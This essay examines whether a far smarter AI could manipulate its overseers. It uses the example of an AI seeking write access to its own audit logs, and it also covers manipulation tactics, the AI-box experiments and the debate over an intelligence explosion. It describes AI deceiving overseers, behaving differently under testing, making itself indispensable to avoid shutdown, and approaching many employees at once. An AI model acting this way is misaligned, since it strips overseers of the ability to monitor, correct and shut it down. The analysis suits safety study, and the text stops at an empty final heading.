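# Could AI manipulate people by being smarter than them, and will it ever be that much smarter?

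## The dispute and its terms

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have long worried that such a system could manipulate the people who control it. The concern predates the technology. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that the mathematicians I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener both worried that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Alan Turing raised the same possibility in a piece published after his death, in which, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), he cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

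Some argue that an AI system far more intelligent than its supervisors could talk, trick or pressure them into giving up control. Others think this is unlikely even for a very capable system. They argue that gains in intelligence run into limits, that power comes more from tools and institutions than from intellect, and that AI works inside social systems that constrain it.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to maintain its software, and one engineer supervises it. The system can edit most of the code but not the logs that record its own actions. It asks the engineer for write access to those logs and says that a corrupted entry is blocking an urgent repair. The engineer can grant access in a few seconds, but the system should not have it, because the company relies on the logs to notice if the system misbehaves. The dispute is over whether a much more intelligent system could reliably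 get both this engineer and whoever checks the engineer's decisions to agree.

### Terms

An *overseer* is a person who evaluates, approves, restricts or can shut down an AI system. The engineer is an overseer, and so is the executive who could cancel the project.

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. If the log entry really is corrupted and the system explains the fault accurately, the engineer who agrees has been persuaded fairly, though agreeing may still be a mistake. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement through deception, pressure or known weaknesses. *Deception* means leading someone to a false belief that serves the deceiver's ends, as the system would if it invented the corrupted entry. Manipulation can also be truthful. For example, the system could wait to make an accurate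 request until the end of a long shift, when this engineer tends to approve things unread.

In practice, fair persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that manipulative outputs are difficult to identify and evaluate, and that rules against them would probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. Developers could train models to produce only true statements, but they would first have to define truth, and such training can reward deception that is harder to detect.

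*Superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. The *intelligence gap* is the difference in cognitive ability between an AI system and the people, with their tools, who oversee it. An engineer who has a second AI system check every request faces a smaller gap than one who reads the requests alone. Researchers are developing this kind of AI-assisted supervision, called scalable oversight. The gap can therefore be wide without superintelligence, and tools might make it narrower than a superintelligent system's abilities alone would suggest.

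In this dispute, intelligence means ability at tasks such as proving theorems, writing code, and predicting what a person will do next. Power means the ability to change the world. The two often go together, but it is possible to have one without the other. In the example, the engineer has the power to grant access because the company gave it to her, and she would still have it even if the system beat her at every possible test. The system can use its intelligence to gain power over the logs only by influencing the engineer or by some other route, such as exploiting a flaw in the permission software. Much of the disagreement is about how much power a given amount of intelligence can yield.

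The last term, *loss of control*, has no settled meaning. Here it refers to a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. This closely follows the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*; the 2025 edition instead referred to having no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the term more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If the engineer's company could not modify its system for a week and then recovered at modest cost, that would seem to meet the European definition but not the one used here. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares a range of definitions and finds them too diverse to yield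 a common one. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, has proposed a scale of three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

Manipulation is also only one way of losing control. The 2025 report distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, resembles the passive kind on a small scale. The 2026 report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. An engineer could hand over the logs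 in the same way without anyone manipulating her. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption could cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it.

### The argument in five premises

The case for worry is easier to examine as a series of steps. It needs all five of these:

1. AI will greatly exceed humans in intelligence.
2. That superiority includes, or yields, superior influence over people.
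3. The influence is strong enough to move the particular people and institutions that control the system.
4. The system would use it against their wishes.
5. The result could not be corrected in time.

Opponents of the first premise hold that progress will slow or level off well before AI is decisively smarter than people. Some, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, have defended a bottleneck argument, which says that improving one part of a complex system exposes limits in the other parts. If they are right, the engineer never faces a system vastly cleverer than she is.

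An opponent can accept a vast gap in intelligence and still deny the second premise. Influence may depend on trust, standing and shared history as much as on reasoning, or skilled humans may already be close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. A system that finds proofs no mathematician could find might be only slightly better than a good salesman at persuading people.

The third premise concerns getting particular people to act, which is different from shifting the average opinion of a thousand strangers. An AI might have to get a trained engineer to break a rule she knows, and then get her manager not to reverse it. Critics who argue from social systems dispute this premise. Institutions divide authority, require second signatures and keep records, and overseers may have AI help of their own. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, expects personal AI assistants to block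 manipulative messages before they reach anyone. Defenders of the premise can answer that institutions are made of people, and that a capable system would need to influence only enough of them, in the right order.

Premise 4 concerns goals. A system might be able to manipulate its overseers and never do it, just as most people who could cheat an elderly relative do not. What it would do depends on the aims its training produced, and researchers call a mismatch between those aims and what people intended *misalignment*. The 2025 report also separates whether AI systems will develop the capabilities to undermine control from whether some of them would use those capabilities. A system would not need ambitions of its own to do so, since a person could design or instruct it to undermine control. Critics of the premise say that AI has no inborn drive to dominate because people design it rather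 than breeding it by natural selection. As of February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged the evidence insufficient to tell whether and how the capabilities and tendencies of existing systems would scale into loss of control. Because goals are a large subject, what follows mainly tests the other four premises.

The fifth premise determines whether a failure is an embarrassing incident or a disaster. If the company notices the altered logs the next morning and revokes the system's access, the system has manipulated its overseer but little else has happened. Critics expect failures to come gradually and leave time for repair. Defenders reply that a sufficiently capable system would act to prevent the repair, and that some failures leave no chance to try again.

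Because the argument needs every premise, moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise, for example, a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. This helps the critic, who has to refute only one premise. The advantage is limited because the size of the gap in premise 1 affects the later steps. Premises 2, 3 and 5 would have very different probabilities for a system slightly better than its overseers at everything and for one incomparably better. Refuting a premise would also defeat only this argument, and passive loss of control or a break-in through faulty software would remain possible.

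### Where the two sides part

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied how people argue for these positions, using interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has hosted many prominent figures in AI. The 2026 version of the study covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers broke what each guest said about AI into chains of reasoning from premises to a conclusion, and sorted the premises into five types: facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, the risk that AI ends or permanently ruins humanity's future. Of these, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

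They then paired every optimistic chain with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, 7,526 reached incompatible conclusions. For each of these, they looked for the root disagreements, those that did not depend on another disagreement between the same two speakers. On average, causal claims made up 40.1 per cent of the roots and forecasts 25.7 per cent, both well above their share of the premises (28.6 and 10.7 per cent). Value judgements made up 11.1 per cent of the roots, against 16.6 per cent of the premises. Facts were the most common type of premise, at 38.6 per cent, but made up only 19.0 per cent of the roots. The guests mostly did not clash over whether human extinction would be bad, but they differed on how AI works and what it will do.

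One pair in the study resembles the case of the engineer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, told Fridman that the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get past security measures. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, called such arguments unfalsifiable. Truong and colleagues trace the disagreement to whether such arguments have any testable content and whether the story of escape is coherent. Andreessen is questioning whether there is a scientific claim at all, rather than disputing any one of the five premises. Splitting the argument into steps partly answers his objection, because several of the steps, especially the second, can be tested by experiment.

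The study is better evidence of how the debate is structured than of who is right. One host chose which guests to invite, so the number of speakers who make an argument does not show how sound it is or how widely researchers accept it. Language models did the coding, with two working separately at each stage and a third making the final decision. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted chains, found no fabrications and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the chains with summaries written by language models rather than with the interviews. Locating the exact point of conflict was harder, and for existential risk the two working models agreed on it 59.9 per cent of the time. The finding about values still has some outside support. Truong and colleagues cite a months-long collaboration between opposing experts, run by a different team, which also traced their disagreement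 to causal models and forecasts.

The researchers also catalogued the causal stories that guests told, 32 pessimistic and 38 optimistic, and grouped them under five questions. The table below instead matches some of these stories to the five premises. The match is loose because one story can relate to several premises.

| Premise | Stories that support it | Stories that oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Far greater intelligence | Rapid progress outpaces safety and foresight (9 chains, 9 speakers) | No credible near-term path to superintelligence (10 chains, 10 speakers); bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion (1 chain, 1 speaker) |
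| 2. Superior influence | Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable (6 chains, 4 speakers) | None directly |
| 3. Enough to move the overseers | Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable (as above) | Rival and defensive AI systems keep each other in check (3 chains, 2 speakers) |
| 4. Use against their wishes | Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity (14 chains, 12 speakers) | AI without evolved drives has no motive to threaten people (6 chains, 5 speakers) |
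| 5. No correction in time | Safety failures are irreversible (3 chains, 3 speakers) | Oversight and shutdown mechanisms can manage the risk (4 chains, 4 speakers); physical limits prevent a fast takeover (2 chains, 2 speakers) |

The story about the intelligence gap is the closest in the catalogue to the argument from manipulation. In it, AI surpasses humans, a more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and humans therefore can't control it or negotiate with it. Only four speakers told this story. One speaker made the bottleneck argument, which would block the story's first step by ruling out an intelligence explosion (rapid, self-reinforcing growth in capability caused by AI improving AI).

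The gap in the second row is more surprising. None of the 38 optimistic stories directly denies that a much more intelligent system would be much better at influencing people. Guests who doubted the danger said instead that superintelligence was far off, that it would have no reason to harm anyone, or that people could contain it. Both sides seem to have argued little about whether greater intelligence would bring greater influence.

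## The case that a much smarter system could manipulate its overseers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did take up that question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its sixth chapter describes the skills an AI would need to take control of the world, which Bostrom calls superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists several of them, including intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing (reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition) and social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control.

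Bostrom argues that an AI could use some skills to gain others, so it would not need to start out with social skill. AI systems might have very uneven abilities, and one could be brilliant at programming but clumsy with people. If it were very good at AI research, it could build the social skill it lacked, perhaps by designing a better version of itself. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states the resulting premise in strong terms: a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. The outline treats the system's goals separately, in premise 4.

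Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a 2023 post that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", but gave no reasons (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). If he is right, premise 1 matters less than it seems, because a system could out-argue its overseers while still being worse than them at much else. People would also get some experience of very persuasive machines before they had to contain a superintelligent one.

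Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, has made this case publicly for several years. In October 2023, he predicted that AI would learn to manipulate people so that they would not switch it off (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*). At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he dismissed technology companies' plans for keeping advanced AI under human oversight, saying that the systems would be much smarter than people and would have "all sorts of ways to get around that" (Dataconomy, 2025, *AI's co-creator warns it could destroy us unless we change this*).

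Hinton's 2026 warnings are more about motives than ability. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying in September that AI may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody intends harm. In October he told *The Telegraph* that humanity would be "toast" unless developers made AI care about people. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that no one has a reliable way of doing this. Hinton appears to take premises 2 and 3 as settled and place his hopes in premise 4. He is less certain about the technology in general. Egypt Independent reported that he told an interviewer in 2026 that nobody has a clue what AI will be like in ten years.

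These people mean different things by manipulation. In the strongest version of the claim, the right words would be enough to control someone. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that a mind faster and better than a human's "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Amadori and colleagues also quote Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, who suggested that AI might learn exactly what to say to make people do what it wants, in which case letting it send emails would give it vast power.

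Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, described a milder form of manipulation in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he thinks an AI working against a company or government could recruit human allies and set people who want different things against each other. If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or whether officials or companies were abusing it. The AI would benefit if enough people hesitated for long enough, even if none of its messages were irresistible.

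### How the manipulation would work

Proponents describe several ways a system could manipulate its overseers. Some require superior intellect, while others require only speed, many copies of the system, or access to the right people. The earlier example of the engineer whose AI system seeks write access to its own logs can illustrate all of them.

The system would have to predict how the engineer would respond to different requests. Superior intelligence seems to matter most here, because a more intelligent system should be able to infer more from the same evidence. Familiarity can partly replace intelligence, though. A colleague of ten years may predict her responses very well without being especially clever.

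With a model of the listener, the system could search through many possible messages and send the most promising one. Suppose that how strongly different messages would move the engineer follows a bell curve. If the system could predict each effect perfectly, the best of 10 random messages would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million about 4.9. If its predictions are imperfect, these gains are multiplied by the correlation between the predicted and real effects. With a correlation of 0.3, the most promising of a million messages would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, barely more than the 1.4 expected from the most promising of 10 with a correlation of 0.9. A fast computer can produce a million candidates, but it gains little from them without a good model of the listener.

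The bell curve is an assumption, and Yudkowsky would probably reject it. His claim about the text-only terminal implies that a few very rare messages have effects far larger than the curve predicts. In a talk that Amadori and colleagues quote, he said that people's poor understanding of the brain makes it "a great place to exploit". Such messages may exist, but our poor understanding of the brain is not evidence that they do.

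To control what the engineer knows, a system mostly needs access. If the same system maintains the software and writes her daily summary of it, it can leave things out or choose when to tell her. Dishonest contractors do this to clients who are smarter than they are. Intelligence would help the system keep its story consistent with what she can check elsewhere.

Gaining trust depends more on time than on intelligence. The system could make two hundred accurate requests, after which the engineer may have stopped checking, and then make a false one. To do this, it would need to keep the same aim for months and behave well whenever someone was testing it. Gibbs reports that Christiano said in another of his Toronto lectures that AI systems can already notice when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

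The system could also offer real benefits. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore list offers that a confined AI might make, such as great wealth for whoever frees it, or cures for all diseases if it gets outside resources. Superior intellect matters here because only a very capable system could deliver things that nobody else can. Even an honest offer can be dangerous, because people may come to depend on the system. Amadori and colleagues describe a system making itself indispensable to the people who decide whether to shut it down. They quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects some systems to persuade their overseers that an easily accessible off-switch is a needless liability.

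Finally, the system could approach many people at once. Suppose that any one of 100 employees can grant access to the logs and that each has a 2 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Fraudulent emails work the same way, and their senders need no special insight into anybody. However, anyone who refuses might report the attempt, and the method works badly where several people have to agree.

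A system no smarter than its overseers could therefore use much of this mechanism, if it were fast, patient and well placed. This means a company could reduce the danger without matching the system's intelligence, for example by having a separate program write the engineer's summaries.

### Chess, children and apes

When critics ask what a superintelligent system would say to the engineer, proponents usually answer that they can't know. Amadori and colleagues found that the writers they surveyed considered the course of events after a loss of control unpredictable but still forecast how it would end. Yudkowsky and others defend making such a forecast by comparing it with chess. An amateur can be almost certain that she will lose to the best chess program even though she can't predict its moves. If she could predict them, she would play as well as it does.

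The reasoning is sound for chess, where the Elo rating system puts it into a formula. A player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula can be trusted because ratings are estimated from an enormous number of games, but no comparable record exists for superintelligent systems and overseers.

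Chess also differs from the engineer's situation because its rules are fixed, both players have full information, and a player who walks away loses. The last difference matters most, because the engineer can keep the logs safe by closing the chat window, then wait until Monday or telephone her manager. A chess player can also force a response by putting the opponent in check, but no message can force the engineer to grant access in that way. Proponents can reply that refusing has downsides too, since her company built the system to use it, and every delay costs money if the repair really is urgent.

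Rules that aren't fixed and information that is hidden could help either side. A smarter system might find moves its overseers did not know existed, such as breaking into the permission software while the engineer is considering the request. But hidden information also adds luck, which tends to help the weaker player. An amateur can beat a professional at poker for an evening but will almost never beat a grandmaster at chess.

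The more skilled player does not always win, even in games with fixed rules. A chess program that started with only a king and pawns against a full set of pieces would lose to a competent amateur. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. The chess comparison therefore works only if greater skill can make enough of a difference in persuading the engineer, and if the system does not start at too great a disadvantage. Critics who deny premises 2 and 3 are disputing those conditions, so the comparison can't refute them.

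Hinton prefers to compare people to small children. Entrepreneur reported him saying at the Las Vegas conference that an AI could control humans as easily as an adult gets a three-year-old to complete a task by promising candy. This comparison is closer to the engineer's case than chess is, because the adult is influencing someone's choice. But the adult also owns the candy, is physically stronger, and has the authority of a grown-up. Adults also know a lot about children from having been children and from watching them. These advantages make it hard to say how much of the adult's success comes from intelligence.

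A commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed a harder test, which was to convince a two-year-old who hates you to eat their vegetables. A stubborn child can resist a much smarter adult. Parents also teach children to refuse sweets from strangers, which gives some protection even to a child who could never win an argument with the stranger. Hinton also uses parent and child to make a hopeful point. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK, he compared the future relationship between AI and humanity to that between a mother and her child. A mother is vastly more intelligent than her baby, and she gives it much of what it needs because she cares about it.

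The comparison with apes involves a larger gap in intelligence. Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and others make the same point about chimpanzees. The animals have no idea what a rifle or a land title is, and could not have planned against either. This is a strong argument that intelligence can lead to power, but a much weaker one about manipulation, because humans gained their power over apes through tools, numbers and knowledge built up over many generations, not by persuading them. A single unarmed person would do badly in a fight with a chimpanzee. Unlike the developers of an AI system, the apes also never designed or tested humans or had a way to switch them off.

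Hunting is a better parallel. Hunters lure ducks with wooden decoys, which work because ducks tend to land where other ducks are. This is manipulation across a wide gap in intelligence, and it works reliably. However, hunters learned it by watching ducks rather than by reasoning from first principles.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky tried to test the strong version of the claim in 2002. People had told him that developers could keep a dangerous AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to a human, and that they themselves would never agree to release it. He offered to play the AI in a private chat lasting at least two hours, with the doubter as gatekeeper, and to pay a small sum if the gatekeeper didn't release him. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out.

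After the second game, Yudkowsky published a set of rules and said he had followed those for the AI player in both games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and cannot win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including flat refusal. A single gatekeeper has sole authority over the decision. The players may reveal only the result unless both consent to reveal more. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy to stop people from reading a transcript and concluding that they would have done better.

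His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three further games. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first game and lost the next two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He said only that there was no clever trick to his method and that he "did it the hard way".

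That makes three wins in five games. Even if the five were a fair sample, they would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Five games are also too few to show that gatekeepers are harder to persuade when more money is at stake. If the stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would be wins 30 per cent of the time.

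Others have repeated the exercise with mixed results. Justin Corwin played 26 games with people he approached himself and set no time limit. Bloom and Multicore report that he, like Yudkowsky, got out in many of his games but not all. In 2013 a LessWrong member writing as Tuxedage lost his first game as the AI and then beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, as he recounts in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. (The other win in the title was as gatekeeper.) He lost the next two games he reported. In later games, the gatekeeper let the AI out in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, but not in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* or *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*.

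Tuxedage was more open about his methods than Yudkowsky. He prepared a script, relied on emotion, and looked for a weakness specific to his opponent, because he did not believe an easy, universal one existed. He also changed the rules so that gatekeepers could not browse the web or answer every message with a single letter. Even so, he thought the gatekeeper should win by default and called exceptions a statistical anomaly. He advised people not to play against friends, partly because a friend can tailor the arguments better.

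All this is weak evidence about superintelligence, and Yudkowsky himself called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Without transcripts, outsiders can't tell why the gatekeepers gave in. One might have reasoned that a win for the AI would make the public take the danger more seriously, which would be a reason to release a pretend AI but not a real one. The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who favoured boxing as a safety measure and could not imagine being persuaded, so nearly everyone involved already took arguments about AI seriously. A commenter on Tuxedage's post wondered whether such people are easier to persuade than the general public.

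The role-play makes persuasion easier in some ways and harder in others. The AI player decides what happens in the story, so if the gatekeeper tests a promised cancer cure, the cure works, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. A real overseer could check the cure, take time to decide and ask other people. A real overseer would also have far more reason to refuse, because releasing a real AI could be a catastrophe, while a gatekeeper who releases a fictional one loses a bet at most. But the AI player is only human, has only a couple of hours, and cannot offer anything real.

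The games do undermine a popular argument by showing that someone's failure to think of a persuasive message is poor evidence that none exists. Russell and McFadzean were both confident that they would refuse to let the AI out, and McFadzean reportedly could not imagine anything that even a superhuman AI might say to change his mind, yet both released it. SoundLogic, after some thought, no longer endorsed his decision to release the AI, and he described having gone through a phase of wanting to let it out. Such a temporary change of mind would be enough if release were irreversible. But in these games ordinary people persuaded single gatekeepers who had sole authority over release. The results are a better argument against giving one person that authority than for the special powers of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers, but said he had no time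 to run it.

### Whether thinking is enough

A critic might accept that greater intelligence helps a system model people but doubt that it helps much, because knowledge of people comes from dealing with them. A system can't deduce through reasoning alone that a particular engineer distrusts urgent requests because a former colleague's urgent request once caused an outage. It has to learn that from her or from someone who knows her. If the available data limits prediction, a system a thousand times more intelligent than a good salesman might predict her behaviour only slightly better, because both would be working from the same few facts.

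Proponents reply that AI has more data about people than any human ever had. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments, sales pitches, confessions and fraud. Hinton has said that the models absorb patterns of persuasion from this text. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* reports his claim, citing earlier studies, that AI was about as good as a person at manipulating someone, and better if both could see the target's Facebook page. AI systems also talk with huge numbers of people every day, and their developers can observe which replies users like, ignore or act on.

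Hinton's example partly supports the critic. As he describes the studies, the AI gained its advantage when it received personal information, which suggests that a lack of data was at least part of what had limited it. Researchers have since measured AI persuasion in much larger experiments. Both sides can agree that a smarter mind makes better use of the same data, but they disagree about how soon it would have learned everything useful from that data.

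The feedback is also less useful for learning to manipulate people than its quantity suggests. Most written records show what people said to each other but not what would have happened if someone had said something else, so it is hard to learn from them which words made the difference. A developer could fill that gap by randomly varying a model's replies to millions of users and comparing the results. But a deployed model does not usually retrain itself as it talks. Its developers collect the data and decide what to train on, so a system trying to become more manipulative would have to learn through the people it was trying to manipulate. They might help it by accident, since training on users' approval can reward flattery.

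Tactics that work on the average user may fail to persuade a trained overseer to break a rule. There are few such overseers, and a failed attempt on one may put the others on guard, so the system can't practise on them freely. It might not need to, because a system that has worked with an engineer for a year has a record of which requests she questioned, which she approved without reading, and at what time of day. It could build up that record without doing anything suspicious, and so could a less intelligent system in the same position.

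## The case that AI may never be decisively smarter

Premise 1 is that AI will greatly exceed humans in intelligence. If it is false, the engineer may face a system that is faster or more patient than she is, but not one that can outthink everyone at her company. The classic argument for the premise is I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

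Most sceptics dispute this process. Their arguments concern how quickly AI could improve and whether it would stop improving near the level of the best humans, two questions that are easy to confuse.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, made a well-known version of the case in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a designer can't make something more intelligent just by improving its brain, because intelligence develops together with a body, an environment and an upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence. Chollet also observed that people with extraordinarily high IQs do not acquire extraordinary power. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body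 in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. He accepts that any mind needs some experience to solve a particular problem, but says it may not need much. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days, it reinvented all of Go strategy on its own and then beat the world's best players, which no human could do.

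Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. The rules are exact, so a computer can play any number of games against itself and always determine who won. Programming and much of mathematics are similar, because a computer can often check an answer easily. Manipulating the engineer is different, because nobody has a simulator of her that shows which messages would have worked. The Go example is therefore stronger evidence that AI could become superhuman at technical work than at dealing with people.

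Chollet also cited a theorem that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems, and he concluded that general intelligence does not exist. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky objects that the real world contains patterns, whereas most of the problems in that average do not. His example is a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule due to Laplace gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is about 0.67 after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, though it would be useless if every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely. A person who can also spot a pattern such as strict alternation will do well in even more cases. One method can therefore be more general than another in a world like ours, and the theorem does not limit how general a method can be.

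Yudkowsky replies to the point about high IQs that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from his life about a machine that differed from us by that much. This is fair, but it leaves both sides without direct evidence, because nobody has seen such a mind. Yudkowsky instead asks why Chollet's argument would not also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chollet could answer that culture accounts for the difference, since he describes a smart human raised in the jungle as a hairless ape. But an AI could draw on human culture, because it can learn from most of what people have written down. People can draw on it too, and some critics argue that humans with good tools will keep pace.

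In his essay, Chollet also denied that a single mind could build one greater than itself. He wrote that civilisation builds AI through the work of countless people over long periods, and that a future AI would be one more contributor. Yudkowsky replies that people combine their abilities inefficiently. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with the help of four chess masters. Chess may exaggerate the point, because thousands of players can't easily divide up the choice of a single move. Researchers can divide up work on AI, although an AI could also divide it among many copies of itself.

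### Why progress might slow

Sceptics have a more direct argument from the scientific record. Chollet claims that society spends exponentially more on science but gets roughly steady progress. He illustrated why with a small simulation in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort, and each makes the remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact that this effort allows. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

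He then imagined an AI that used each discovery to improve itself. Every discovery would speed up the search for the next one but add less knowledge than the one before. Chollet calculated that progress could look exponential at first but would eventually fall towards zero. This result depends on his assumption that the pace of discovery is tied to the AI's total knowledge, which levels off in his model. If each discovery instead cut the time to the next by a large enough fixed factor, the AI would quickly reach the same final level of knowledge instead of slowly approaching it. Chollet chose random values for the model because he had no data, and he told readers to give it the weight of something on "a random blog".

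Thorstad (2024), a philosopher, reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Computer chips are the closest case to AI. Manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend called Moore's law, but they needed far more people and money to keep it going because the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

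Thorstad explains this with a comparison to fishing, where the easy fish are caught first and even a better angler is left with the harder ones. He concludes that AI researchers would face the same decline as human researchers, though he concedes that the AI researchers would more easily master a large body of existing knowledge. Yudkowsky agrees that recent science has progressed roughly linearly, but he blames bureaucracy and the need for every new person to learn everything from scratch.

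The figures show that research gets harder, but not that self-improving AI would stall. Better AI could add to the effort going into AI research, because developers could run more copies of it or give each copy harder work, whereas better drugs do not produce more drug researchers. Whether progress stalls depends on whether this extra effort would grow faster than the difficulty, which cannot be determined from ordinary fields of research.

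Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If a share *p* of a process runs *s* times faster and the rest does not speed up, the whole process runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of a process can speed up, so the whole can never run more than ten times faster. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments. By the formula, this implies that about 98 per cent of the work would speed up. Neither the tenfold nor the fiftyfold figure comes from measurement, but even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of progress into one.

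Chollet made the stronger claim that no complex system can grow exponentially for long, because some part of it will always hold back the rest. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. That refutes the general claim, but exponential growth need not be explosive. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double.

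Experiments could be a bottleneck, because intelligence does not make a cell culture grow faster. Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models a researcher who chooses which hypothesis to test next. The researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random from hypotheses of which a share *q* are productive. The chance of a productive test is therefore β + (1 − β)*q*. If half of all hypotheses are productive, a researcher with β = 0.9 makes progress only 1.7 times as fast as one with β = 0.1. This advantage approaches a factor of nine, the ratio of the two β values, as productive hypotheses become rare. In the simulations, even a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time when each test was slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were 100 times faster.

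Luuk's definition of intelligence limits the advantage. Since β can't exceed 1, nothing could outperform a researcher with β = 0.1 by more than a factor of ten, and nobody knows which value describes a human scientist. The simulated researchers also can't invent quicker tests. The point about waiting for results is sound, but as Luuk acknowledges, it applies least to purely digital work. Much AI research is digital, though it also needs scarce computing power.

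### Growth without an explosion

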